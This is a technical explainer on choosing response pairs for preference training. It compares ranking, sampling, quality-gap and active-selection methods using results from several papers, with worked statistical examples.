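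It also depends on the judge being right each time, because one mistake can eliminate the best response. If the judge picks the better response 90% of the time, the best response has a 90% chance of winning when it comes last, because it has to win only one comparison. When it is in the opening pair, it has to win four, and its chance falls to 66%. Averaged over all positions, the best response wins 75% of the time, or 47% if the judge is only 75% accurate.

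For larger pools, a tournament bracket picks the best response more reliably than having responses challenge the current winner one by one. With eight responses and a 75% accurate judge, the best response wins 42% of the time in a bracket and 34% of the time in the one-by-one format. Both formats take seven comparisons.

Ties cause a different problem. The five responses come from the same model, so the judge often couldn't choose between them. Chen and colleagues keep the current winner after a tie, and if all four comparisons tie, they keep the first response. They argue that it is at least as good as the others, but even if so, a pair built from it reflects the order of the responses rather than a preference, so a team should drop the prompt or generate new responses. They also propose a version that needs fewer comparisons, which stops at the first one without a tie and takes its winner.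 If the opening comparison is decisive, the other three responses are never compared, so generating five has no advantage over generating two.

Despite these weaknesses, iterative pairwise ranking did better in their tests than ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response separately. They ranked responses from Llama 3.1 8B and checked the resulting pairs with another model, Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral agreed with 82% of the pairs when Llama 3.1 70B did the ranking, and with 75% when ArmoRM scored the responses. Agreement was 66% when the 70B model picked from all five responses at once. On biomedical questions, which are further from most reward models' training data, agreement was 83% with iterative ranking and 59% with ArmoRM.

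The effect on the trained policy is less clear. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 73.1% after DPO on the ranked pairs and 58.1% after DPO on ArmoRM's. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical prompts, the rates were 80.5% and 79.9%. Mixtral judged both the pairs and the benchmarks, so part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from preferences that Mixtral and Llama share as judges.

### Choosing two responses before anyone judges

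A knockout spends most of its judgements on responses that will not be in the final pair. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, instead pick two responses from a large pool without any judgements and send only those for labelling. Their method, AEPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes up to 128 responses to a prompt.
2. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and a standard formula gives the similarity of every two responses. Identical responses have a similarity of 1.
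3. Each response gets a representativeness score, which is its average similarity to the rest of the pool. This stands in for quality, on the theory that what a model writes repeatedly is usually sensible.
4. AEPO scores every possible pair and sends the one with the highest score to the judge.

With two responses a and b, the score is

representativeness(a) + representativeness(b) − λ × similarity(a, b)

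where λ sets how much diversity counts. Suppose half the pool recommends one solution to a problem and half another. Responses that agree have a similarity of 0.95, and responses that disagree 0.60, so each has a representativeness of about 0.78. There is also one off-topic response, with a similarity of 0.30 to everything else. The scores are then:

| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
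| Two responses with the same solution | 1.55 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| One response with each solution | 1.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| One solution and the off-topic response | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

When the diversity weight λ is 1, the judge compares the two solutions, which is the most useful comparison. If diversity has no weight, near-duplicates score just as well, and if it has too much, the off-topic response is selected.

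Jinnai and Honda compared AEPO with labelling more responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. They held the number of judgements constant, so labelling four responses per prompt meant using half the prompts. One reward model supplied the labels, and another measured how often the trained Mistral 7B model's responses beat those of the model it was trained from. The win rates below are averages of three runs, with λ set to 1. The harmlessness prompts try to draw out harmful answers.

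| What the judge labels | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses, all prompts | 57.1 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| Four responses, half the prompts | 58.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Eight responses, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Two responses picked by AEPO, all prompts | 60.3 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| All 128 responses, all prompts (64 times the budget) | 67.3 | 64.9 | 72.4 |

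AEPO beat random pairs by about three points on two of the datasets. On helpfulness it gained little, and labelling eight responses per prompt on fewer prompts worked better. With a third reward model, AEPO scored slightly below random pairs on helpfulness, at 59.5 against 60.7. On AlpacaFarm, setting λ to 0 lowered AEPO's win rate to 55.3, below random pairs, as one would expect if AEPO then picks near-duplicates.

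The budget in this experiment is the number of scored responses, so a pair takes two judgements and a pool of eight takes eight. If people compare responses instead, a pair takes one judgement, while finding the best and worst of eight requires ten. The eight-response strategy could then cover only a tenth as many prompts as the pair strategy, which would probably remove its advantage on helpfulness.

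As the last row of the table shows, scoring every response on AlpacaFarm added another seven points over AEPO. AEPO favours typical responses, so it tends to skip outstanding ones, which are often unlike the rest of the pool. The labels also came from a reward model, which is not subject to fatigue or inconsistency, so the gains with human annotators could differ. Still, AEPO adds only computing time, and generating 128 short responses with a small model can cost less than one careful human label.

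### Should the policy write the responses?

AEPO works with responses from any source. Pan and colleagues found that a small share of on-policy data helped. They took off-policy pairs based on UltraFeedback prompts and mixed in rejected responses written by the policy, so that 10% or 20% of the data was on-policy. With strong chosen responses, the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%. With weaker chosen responses, it rose from 25.8 to 27.7 at 10% and 27.4 at 20%. Improving the chosen responses raised the score more than adding on-policy data did, and doing both worked best. However, scores on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points in the stronger mix.

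Training entirely on the policy's own responses is riskier. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models with DPO on either UltraFeedback pairs or pairs of the model's own responses to the same prompts. The same small preference model labelled both datasets. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Its last column shows how often the model's own responses beat those from UltraFeedback in direct comparisons before training.

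| Model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback responses | Own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (fine-tuned only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Only Llama 3, which Meta had already trained extensively on preference data, did better on its own responses. Three of the other four models ended up worse than they started. The order of training also mattered. Zephyr scored 33.3 after one round on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own responses, compared with 23.8 after two rounds on UltraFeedback and 19.2 after two on its own responses.

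Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and then good ones to refine what it has learned. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were off-policy for Zephyr but better and less varied than UltraFeedback's. Zephyr scored 13.5 in the first round, almost the same as with its own responses. In the second round it scored 29.3, much closer to its score with its own responses than to its score with UltraFeedback's. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data therefore came from quality, though Zephyr still scored four points higher with its own responses in the second round.

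A team can use the last column of the table as a cheap check before committing to either source. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the team trains on them. Otherwise, it starts with the outside responses. (The paper's formula for this share reverses the two sources, but its decision rule and results fit only this reading.) The check got one case wrong, when Zephyr had already trained on its own responses. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts and four comparisons per prompt, all made by a model. With human judges, one comparison on each of 200 prompts gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 40% from 50%.

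*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason why the pool matters. It studies Identity Preference Optimization, a close relative of DPO. In the method's ideal solution, training raises a response's log-probability in proportion to how often that response beats the others in the pool. Suppose an excellent response has a Bradley-Terry score of 2 and a good one has a score of 1. Against poor responses with a score of −3, they win 99% and 98% of the time, so training barely separates them. Against other good responses with a score of 1, they win 73% and 50% of the time, so training clearly favors the excellent one.

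The same mechanism can destabilize training when each round's policy generates the next round's responses. Chen, He and colleagues prove that with aggressive updates and mostly on-policy data, the policy can collapse onto a few responses. If preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the policy can instead oscillate between those responses indefinitely. Keeping some off-policy responses in the pool and updating the starting model less aggressively both make training more stable.

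### When more samples stop helping

In mathematics, a program can check final answers, so sampling a larger pool of solutions takes more computing time but no judgements. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested whether larger pools justify the extra computing time. Their baseline samples N solutions to each problem and pairs one that passes the check with one that fails. They repeated this for several rounds of DPO and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

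| Samples per problem | Llama 3.1 8B: pairs | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Qwen3 4B: score | Qwen3 8B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

Increasing the number of samples from two to sixteen took about five times as long per problem. It lowered the score by a point on Llama and raised it by about a point on the smaller Qwen model.

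Larger pools of attempts produce more pairs because they bring in harder problems. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, two attempts include both a right and a wrong answer 18% of the time, while sixteen attempts do so 81% of the time. But the checker checks only the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose the checker accepts 5% of faulty solutions. Then about 5% of accepted solutions are faulty when the model solves the problem properly half the time, rising to about 49% when it does so only 5% of the time.

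Human experts who checked real solutions found that accepted solutions were more often faulty when a problem needed more attempts to yield a pair. The share of faulty solutions was 28% for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two language models that checked the same solutions found less than half as many faults, so a model is a poor substitute for human checks here.

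Rao and colleagues' evidence better supports the claim that large pools add little than their stronger conclusion that large pools do harm. When every version trained on 5,000 pairs, Llama scored between 21.3 and 21.4 at all four pool sizes. They describe a drop at sixteen samples, but it doesn't appear in these scores. They also found that the policy drifted more than twice as far from its starting point with sixteen samples as with two, but the sixteen-sample policy had also trained on three times as many pairs. On the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without extended reasoning, the score rose steadily from 33.7 with two samples to 36.3 with sixteen.

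Their alternative, PACE, samples only two solutions per problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form a pair, and if both are right, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of the failed attempts and the correct answer, and has it write a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and has the model finish the solution again from the reasoning alone. If the model reaches the correct answer, the correction becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt the rejected one.

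PACE scored 22.2 on Llama, 57.5 on Qwen3 4B and 57.6 on Qwen3 8B, using about as much compute as sampling two solutions. On Llama, that is only half a point better than the plain two-sample baseline, which is about the variation between runs. Changing the details of the correction had a larger effect. The score fell to 18.0 when the model saw the correct answer but not its own failed attempt, and to 21.0 without the final filter.

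The correction step helped most when the answer key was unreliable. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct answers with "0". With sixteen samples, the model found a solution matching the false answer in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for two samples and 5% for PACE. Matching fewer false answers did not by itself protect the policy, however. After four rounds, the two-sample baseline had the lowest score, at 12.7, compared with 19.1 for sixteen samples and 20.4 for PACE.

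## How far apart the two responses should be

A team that has several responses to a prompt can pair two of similar quality or two that are far apart. Judges often disagree about close pairs, while pairs that are far apart may teach the model little it doesn't already know. Some researchers have found that the quality gap accounts for all of the improvement, others that it hardly matters, and others that too wide a gap does harm. They often varied different things, since a team can widen the gap by using either a higher-quality chosen response or a lower-quality rejected one.

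### What a single label reveals

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. The standard error of a good estimate from n labels is about 1/√(n × information per label), so doubling the information per label halves the number of labels needed to reach the same standard error.

Suppose the Bradley-Terry scores of two responses differ by d. The judge then picks the better one with probability p = sigmoid(d), and one label's information about d is

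p × (1 − p)

A label gives the most information about the gap in quality, 0.25, when the two responses are equal. At a gap of 4, the judge picks the better response 98% of the time, and one more label hardly helps distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 6. By this measure, a team should label close pairs.

A reward model has a different task, however. It has to learn how much some feature is worth across all prompts. Suppose quality depends only on how many parts of a question a response answers, and the unknown is w, the worth of each part. If one response answers x more parts than the other, d equals w × x. A small change in w changes d by x times as much, and information grows with the square of that factor, so a label's information about w is x² × p × (1 − p). If each part is worth one unit, this becomes

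d² × p × (1 − p)

Comparing equal responses now gives no information about what a part is worth, because the judge is split evenly whatever its value. The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where d × (2p − 1) = 2.

| Gap | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the feature's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
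| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

With 100 labels, the standard error of w is 15% of its value at a gap of 2.4 and 41% at a gap of 0.5. Reaching the same precision at the smaller gap would take more than seven times as many labels. But any gap from 1.5 to 3.5 gives at least three quarters of the maximum information per label, so a team needn't measure gaps precisely.

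The best gap is narrower when judges are careless. If a judge guesses on one pair in ten, it falls to just under 2. At that rate of guessing, a pair with a gap of 4 provides less than a quarter of the information it would with a careful judge, because three quarters of the wrong labels are guesses.

The calculation also assumes that the team knows which feature matters. Two responses that are far apart usually differ in several features at once, and one label can't show which of them led to the preference. More fundamentally, the formula describes how well one can estimate quality, while DPO trains a policy on the text of the two responses. The formula gives two terrible responses the same value as two excellent ones with the same gap. It gives a fully predictable label no value, although DPO can still train on that pair.

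### Training on two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether two weak responses can improve a stronger model. They hypothesized that when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, imitating it harms the model or at best does nothing, but training the model to prefer it over a worse response makes the model better than the chosen response.

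The researchers began with a feature that a program can count, the number of bold section headers in a response. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 headers when asked to include some. They had the same model write responses with exactly two, three or nine headers, and then trained it in several ways.

| Training | Headers per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
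| Imitate responses with nine headers | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with three headers | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headers preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headers preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headers preferred to three | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headers reduced the number of headers it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer three headers to two raised the number to 81, with nearly every word in bold. The pairs taught the policy to add headers but set no limit, so the experiment supports the hypothesis and also shows how it can go wrong. Any irrelevant feature that is slightly more common in chosen responses could be amplified in the same way.

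To test general quality, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B, which left responses from fourteen older models. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen response in each pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

In a stricter version, the chosen responses were Llama 3.1 8B's own and the rejected ones came from the 3B model, so the 8B model was never trained on anything better than its own responses. The model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when the researchers swapped the labels, and to 62.7 when they trained the model to imitate its own responses. The 0.4-point gain is small, but scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks.

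Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work in logistic regression. Two teachers label the same data, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. Each teacher's weights are part truth and part error. Subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better one's leaves some truth, because the better teacher has more of it, plus a mixture of both teachers' errors. In a model with many weights, errors unrelated to the student's own rarely reinforce them, so the student improves if training stops in time. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, 2,000 weights are enough for at least nine in ten pairs of teachers to help. But the proof assumes that the teachers are drawn at random, whereas real language models learn from much of the same text, so a policy may share mistakes with the models that write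 its training pairs.

### Model size as a free label

If the difference between two responses is enough, a team can skip the judge and assume that the larger model in a family writes the better response. Geng and colleagues tried this in place of the Tülu 3 preference data, which rely on responses from large models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. They kept the roughly 265,000 prompts and the starting policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks. The last column separately averages three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick the policy into harmful answers.

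| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of the trained policy | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The best free dataset matched the expensive one; its 0.4-point lead is too small to call a win. Its score of 63.4 is the best of five training runs, but the comparison is fair because the Tülu 3 developers also chose the best of several. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, where it scored 55.0 against 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

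Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, was better than the starting policy at math. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the policy scored 31.2. The policy's rise to 42.6 after training could therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. The instruction-following results are cleaner evidence that a policy can improve by training on chosen responses weaker than its own. On IFEval, Qwen scored 64.0, and training raised the policy's score from 71.3 to 78.6.

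The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same responses, the policy trained on the new labels scored 62.9, no better than the one trained on the size rule's free labels. If GPT-4o's labels are assumed correct, a free label is worth 0.37 of a perfect one under the (2p − 1)² rule.

Like any judge, model size makes some errors that are not random. Training on the Qwen 3B pairs lowered resistance to jailbreaks by 15 points. Geng and colleagues suggest that the quality gap was reversed for this behavior, because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1). That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B and the policy trained on those pairs still lost 8 points. Training on the Tülu 3 data lowered resistance by 11 points. A team that uses model size as a label should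 compare the two models on every behavior it cares about, and test the trained policy for side effects whatever the comparison shows.

The smallest models also produce a kind of gap that may not be useful, because it reflects a fault the policy probably didn't have to begin with. Responses from Qwen 0.5B averaged 1,318 tokens, against 777 for the 1.5B model, probably because the 0.5B model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

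### How wide is wide enough?

To test how the gap's size affects training, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave an average gap for each pairing. The trained policies improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

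Before generating a whole dataset, a team can check its own sources against the 0.55 figure by having a judge score both models' responses to 200 prompts. If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across prompts, the average gap has a standard error of 0.08. The 0.55 is an average over a dataset, so it doesn't show whether dropping labelled pairs with smaller gaps would help.

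The policy ended up worse than before training when the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, which DPO's loss permits. Geng and colleagues suspect this did harm because both responses were much better than anything the policy could write, so it was learning to avoid good answers. If that is right, a strong model is a poor source of rejected responses for a weak policy.

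The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to a point. Those from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the policy, helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the policy, stronger ones added little. Imitation helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the policy, and the gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than imitating the 72B model.

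The Olmo 3 researchers used a much wider gap. On ten benchmarks, the model that wrote their chosen responses averaged 83.2 and the one that wrote the rejected responses averaged 35.1, with the policy in between at 70.3. Training the policy to imitate the chosen responses lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven and improved the policy overall. Because the chosen responses came from a model stronger than the policy, the experiment doesn't test whether weak chosen responses are enough.

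The other three fell, including IFEval, which went from 79.7 to 75.2. The larger Qwen model scored 25 points higher than the smaller one on that test, so a wide gap between the two models in a skill does not guarantee that the policy improves at it.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs at first made this model less accurate. The cause was a mechanism from earlier training that spreads tokens evenly across the experts. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on and 5% with it off. Once the developers switched it off, DPO improved helpfulness without harming reasoning. A disappointing result may therefore come from the training set-up, and a team should rule that out before paying for different pairs.

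### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model as Geng and colleagues but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and built six datasets that separately vary the chosen response's score and the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. They report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7.

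| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate falls whenever the chosen score does. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 8.7 points to the win rate when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The score changes differed in size, but chosen quality still had the larger effect per unit, adding 2.3 to 4.0 points compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the gap.

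Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler experiment, in which they sorted the responses to each prompt into five tiers. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from a high-tier one to the worst raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst one, changing the chosen response from a low-tier one to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

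The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. If the reward model's scores behave like Bradley-Terry scores, an average gap of 1.34 means that the better response would win about 79% of the time, so even the smallest gap in the table was clear. The experiment shows that widening a clear gap adds little, as Geng and colleagues also found beyond 0.55 points on their scale. It doesn't cover responses that are nearly equal.

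The two studies still disagree about chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found that improvements stop mattering once the responses are about as good as the policy's own, while Pan and colleagues saw gains at every step. This may be partly because many of UltraFeedback's lower-scoring responses, written by models from 2023, were worse than what the policy could write, and both studies found that quality matters in that range. The choice of benchmark probably contributes too. In the large-gap comparison, better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 8.7 points but scores on a mathematics test by only 0.7. Neither explanation accounts for everything, because Geng and colleagues' best free dataset also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1 to 32.8, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower.

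When the chosen responses are much better than the policy's own, DPO can amount to little more than imitation. Pan and colleagues show this when the chosen responses are fixed and the policy keeps generating the rejected ones. If β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The updates from the rejected responses then average out to zero, because probabilities must sum to one and the policy cannot make everything it writes less likely. This leaves only the push towards the chosen responses and a restraint on drift. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts, against 35.8 for plain imitation of the same chosen responses.

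A team can test whether to spend money on better chosen responses by briefly training the policy to imitate the ones it has. If the policy improves, those responses are still worth copying, and paying for better ones will probably help. If it gets worse, as with Olmo 3, any improvement has to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

### What the theory predicts

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and they base this on their formula for the ideal policy:

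policy ∝ starting model × (chosen distribution / rejected distribution)^(1/β)

Their example sets β to 1 and takes the rejected responses from the starting model, so the starting model cancels out and the ideal policy is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. But their experiments set β to 0.1, where the same formula gives a very different ideal policy.

Suppose the quality of the starting model's responses, the chosen responses and the rejected responses follows three normal distributions with the same spread. The logarithm of the chosen distribution divided by the rejected one is then a straight line, which rises with quality in proportion to the gap. Multiplying the starting model's distribution by the exponential of that line moves its average without changing its spread:

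new average = old average + gap / β

If the starting model and the rejected responses average 0 and the chosen responses average 1, the policy moves to 1 when β is 1, and to 10 when β is 0.1. The quality of the chosen responses matters only through their gap from the rejected ones, so two weak responses would help as much as two strong ones with the same gap. On these assumptions, the formula supports delta learning and allows the policy to move past the chosen responses' average.

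It also suggests one reason the two studies differ. Geng and colleagues set β to 5 or 10, but their version of the loss divides each response's log-probability by its length. For a response of about 700 tokens, that corresponds to a β of 0.007 to 0.014 in ordinary DPO, a seventh to a fourteenth of the value Pan and colleagues used. A lower β restrains the policy less, so Geng and colleagues' policy was freer to move beyond the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues also used lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data, so β was not the only difference.

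An average of 10 is absurd, and the formula also fails on the results in the table above. It predicts that the dataset with the widest gap, 4.51, would produce the best policy, but that dataset came third. Training stops long before the policy reaches the ideal, and the straight line extends far beyond any response in the data.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal spread, but selected responses usually vary less in quality than unselected ones. If the chosen responses have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the others keep a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 averages 2.4 instead of 10, which is still well above the chosen average of 1.

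Pan and colleagues' second argument for a ceiling is their theorem that training gives no push to a response outside the data. The proof treats each response as if it had its own parameter, but in a real network all responses share the same weights. Even if each response did have its own parameter, raising one response's probability would lower others, because the probabilities must sum to one.

The bold-header experiment is a counterexample. No response in its training pairs had more than three headers, yet the policy wrote 81. The theorem still supports a practical warning that training gives no direct evidence about responses unlike any in the data. The policy has to extrapolate there, and the result can be better than the chosen response, or it can be a page of bold words.

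### Where to take the rejected response

A team with an automatic scorer can widen the gap by sampling many candidate responses and pairing the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this rule on pools of increasing size. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from the policy, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM and trained the policy with DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2 with five samples per prompt to 46.9 with twenty, then fell to 43.0 with sixty and 42.0 with four hundred.

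They next studied the choice of the two responses separately. For each prompt, they picked seven responses by score: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Every possible pairing of these gave 21 datasets, which they used to train four models. They then repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose win rate before DPO was 23.8.

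| Rejected response | Best response chosen | Response two deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two deviations above | 28.4 | – |

In the table, when the best response was chosen, rejecting a response anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it gave nearly the same result. Results were clearly worse when the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one, or was the very worst in the pool. Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial, but these results support a looser rule.

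It is less certain why the worst response is such a bad choice. Xiao and colleagues argue that its score is so far below the best one that the pair provides almost no training signal. But DPO's loss uses implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5. That weight falls to about 0.05 once the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 3. The argument therefore works only if the policy also learns to separate these pairs easily. Their training curves suggest that it does, since best-and-worst pairs reached the lowest loss but not the best win rate.

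Another possibility is that the worst of several hundred samples is often broken, for example cut off or incoherent. In a normal distribution, the worst of 400 is only about three standard deviations below the mean, one further than the response that worked best, and that extra distance alone seems unlikely to explain a seven-point drop. A team could check for this problem by reading fifty of its rejected responses.

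For practical use, Xiao and colleagues take the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of the whole pool as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below. The gap matters little because the results are so flat in this range. Under this rule, win rates rose on all four models as the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

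The improvement is modest for the amount of computing. With 400 samples, the best-and-two-below pairs gave a win rate of 49.1, but earlier work quoted in the same paper reached 48.2 with the same model and only five samples. The paper's own five-sample run scored 45.2, so differences in training set-up accounted for about three points, more than the 0.9-point gap between the 400-sample result and the earlier work.

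These experiments depend on a reward model that can score hundreds of responses per prompt, as do selection rules that pick pairs with large gaps before anyone labels them. A team that pays people to compare responses can still use the finding that the rejected response doesn't have to be the worst. It can draw the rejected response at random, as Tunstall and colleagues did with UltraFeedback, and skip the three extra comparisons needed to find the worst of eight. Some of these pairs will be close, but the judge's comparisons can help identify them, and the team can draw again.

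## Choosing pairs with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty

Picking pairs by score requires scoring many responses that never reach the dataset. A reward model can do this cheaply, but a team with a small annotation budget has few labels to train one on. Active selection trains the reward model on labels as they arrive and uses its predictions to choose the next pair to label. Early predictions are often wrong, so the reward model also estimates how uncertain each one is.

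Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system of this kind and compared nine rules for choosing pairs. Their two new rules, which choose pairs with a wide predicted quality gap, gave much better DPO results than random selection for the same number of labels. Three older rules, designed to find the best response or the most uncertain comparison, did worse than random selection.

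### The loop

The system works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. Each gets a random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest, which adds variety.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every response and an uncertainty for every score.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty responses.
4. A judge labels the pair.
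5. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The 60,000 or so UltraFeedback prompts take about 950 rounds.

The judge was Qwen3 235B, a large open model, which rated each response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as UltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge puts 10% on 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, the rating is 4.2. Whole-number ratings tied on 14.7% of UltraFeedback pairs, while the averaged ratings never tied and agreed with the existing label 76.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 73.5% when the judge reasoned before rating, because it then put nearly all the probability on one number.

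### How an ensemble estimates uncertainty

The reward model is an ensemble of 20 small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model. The language model turns a response into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into a score. The heads start from different random weights, so their scores are similar only where the training labels constrain them. The mean of the scores is the predicted score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. With just three heads, for example, scores of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 would give a prediction of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.4.

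Disagreement between heads is a sign that the model lacks data, not that people are evenly split. If many labels have shown an even split between two responses, every head predicts 50%, so the estimated uncertainty is low even though the next label is unpredictable.

Each head minimises the usual reward model loss plus two penalties. The first pulls the head's weights towards their random starting values, which keeps the heads from all settling on the same answer, and it fades over the rounds. The second pulls the two scores in each pair towards an average of zero. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so without this penalty one head's scores could drift to around 10 and another's to around −10. The standard deviation across heads would then be large even if both heads ranked every response the same way.

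The selection rules turn these numbers into confidence bounds:

lower = mean − k × uncertainty, upper = mean + k × uncertainty

Melikidze and colleagues set k to 1 or 2. The bounds on two responses then give a range for the chance that A beats B:

lowest chance = sigmoid(lower(A) − upper(B))

highest chance = sigmoid(upper(A) − lower(B))

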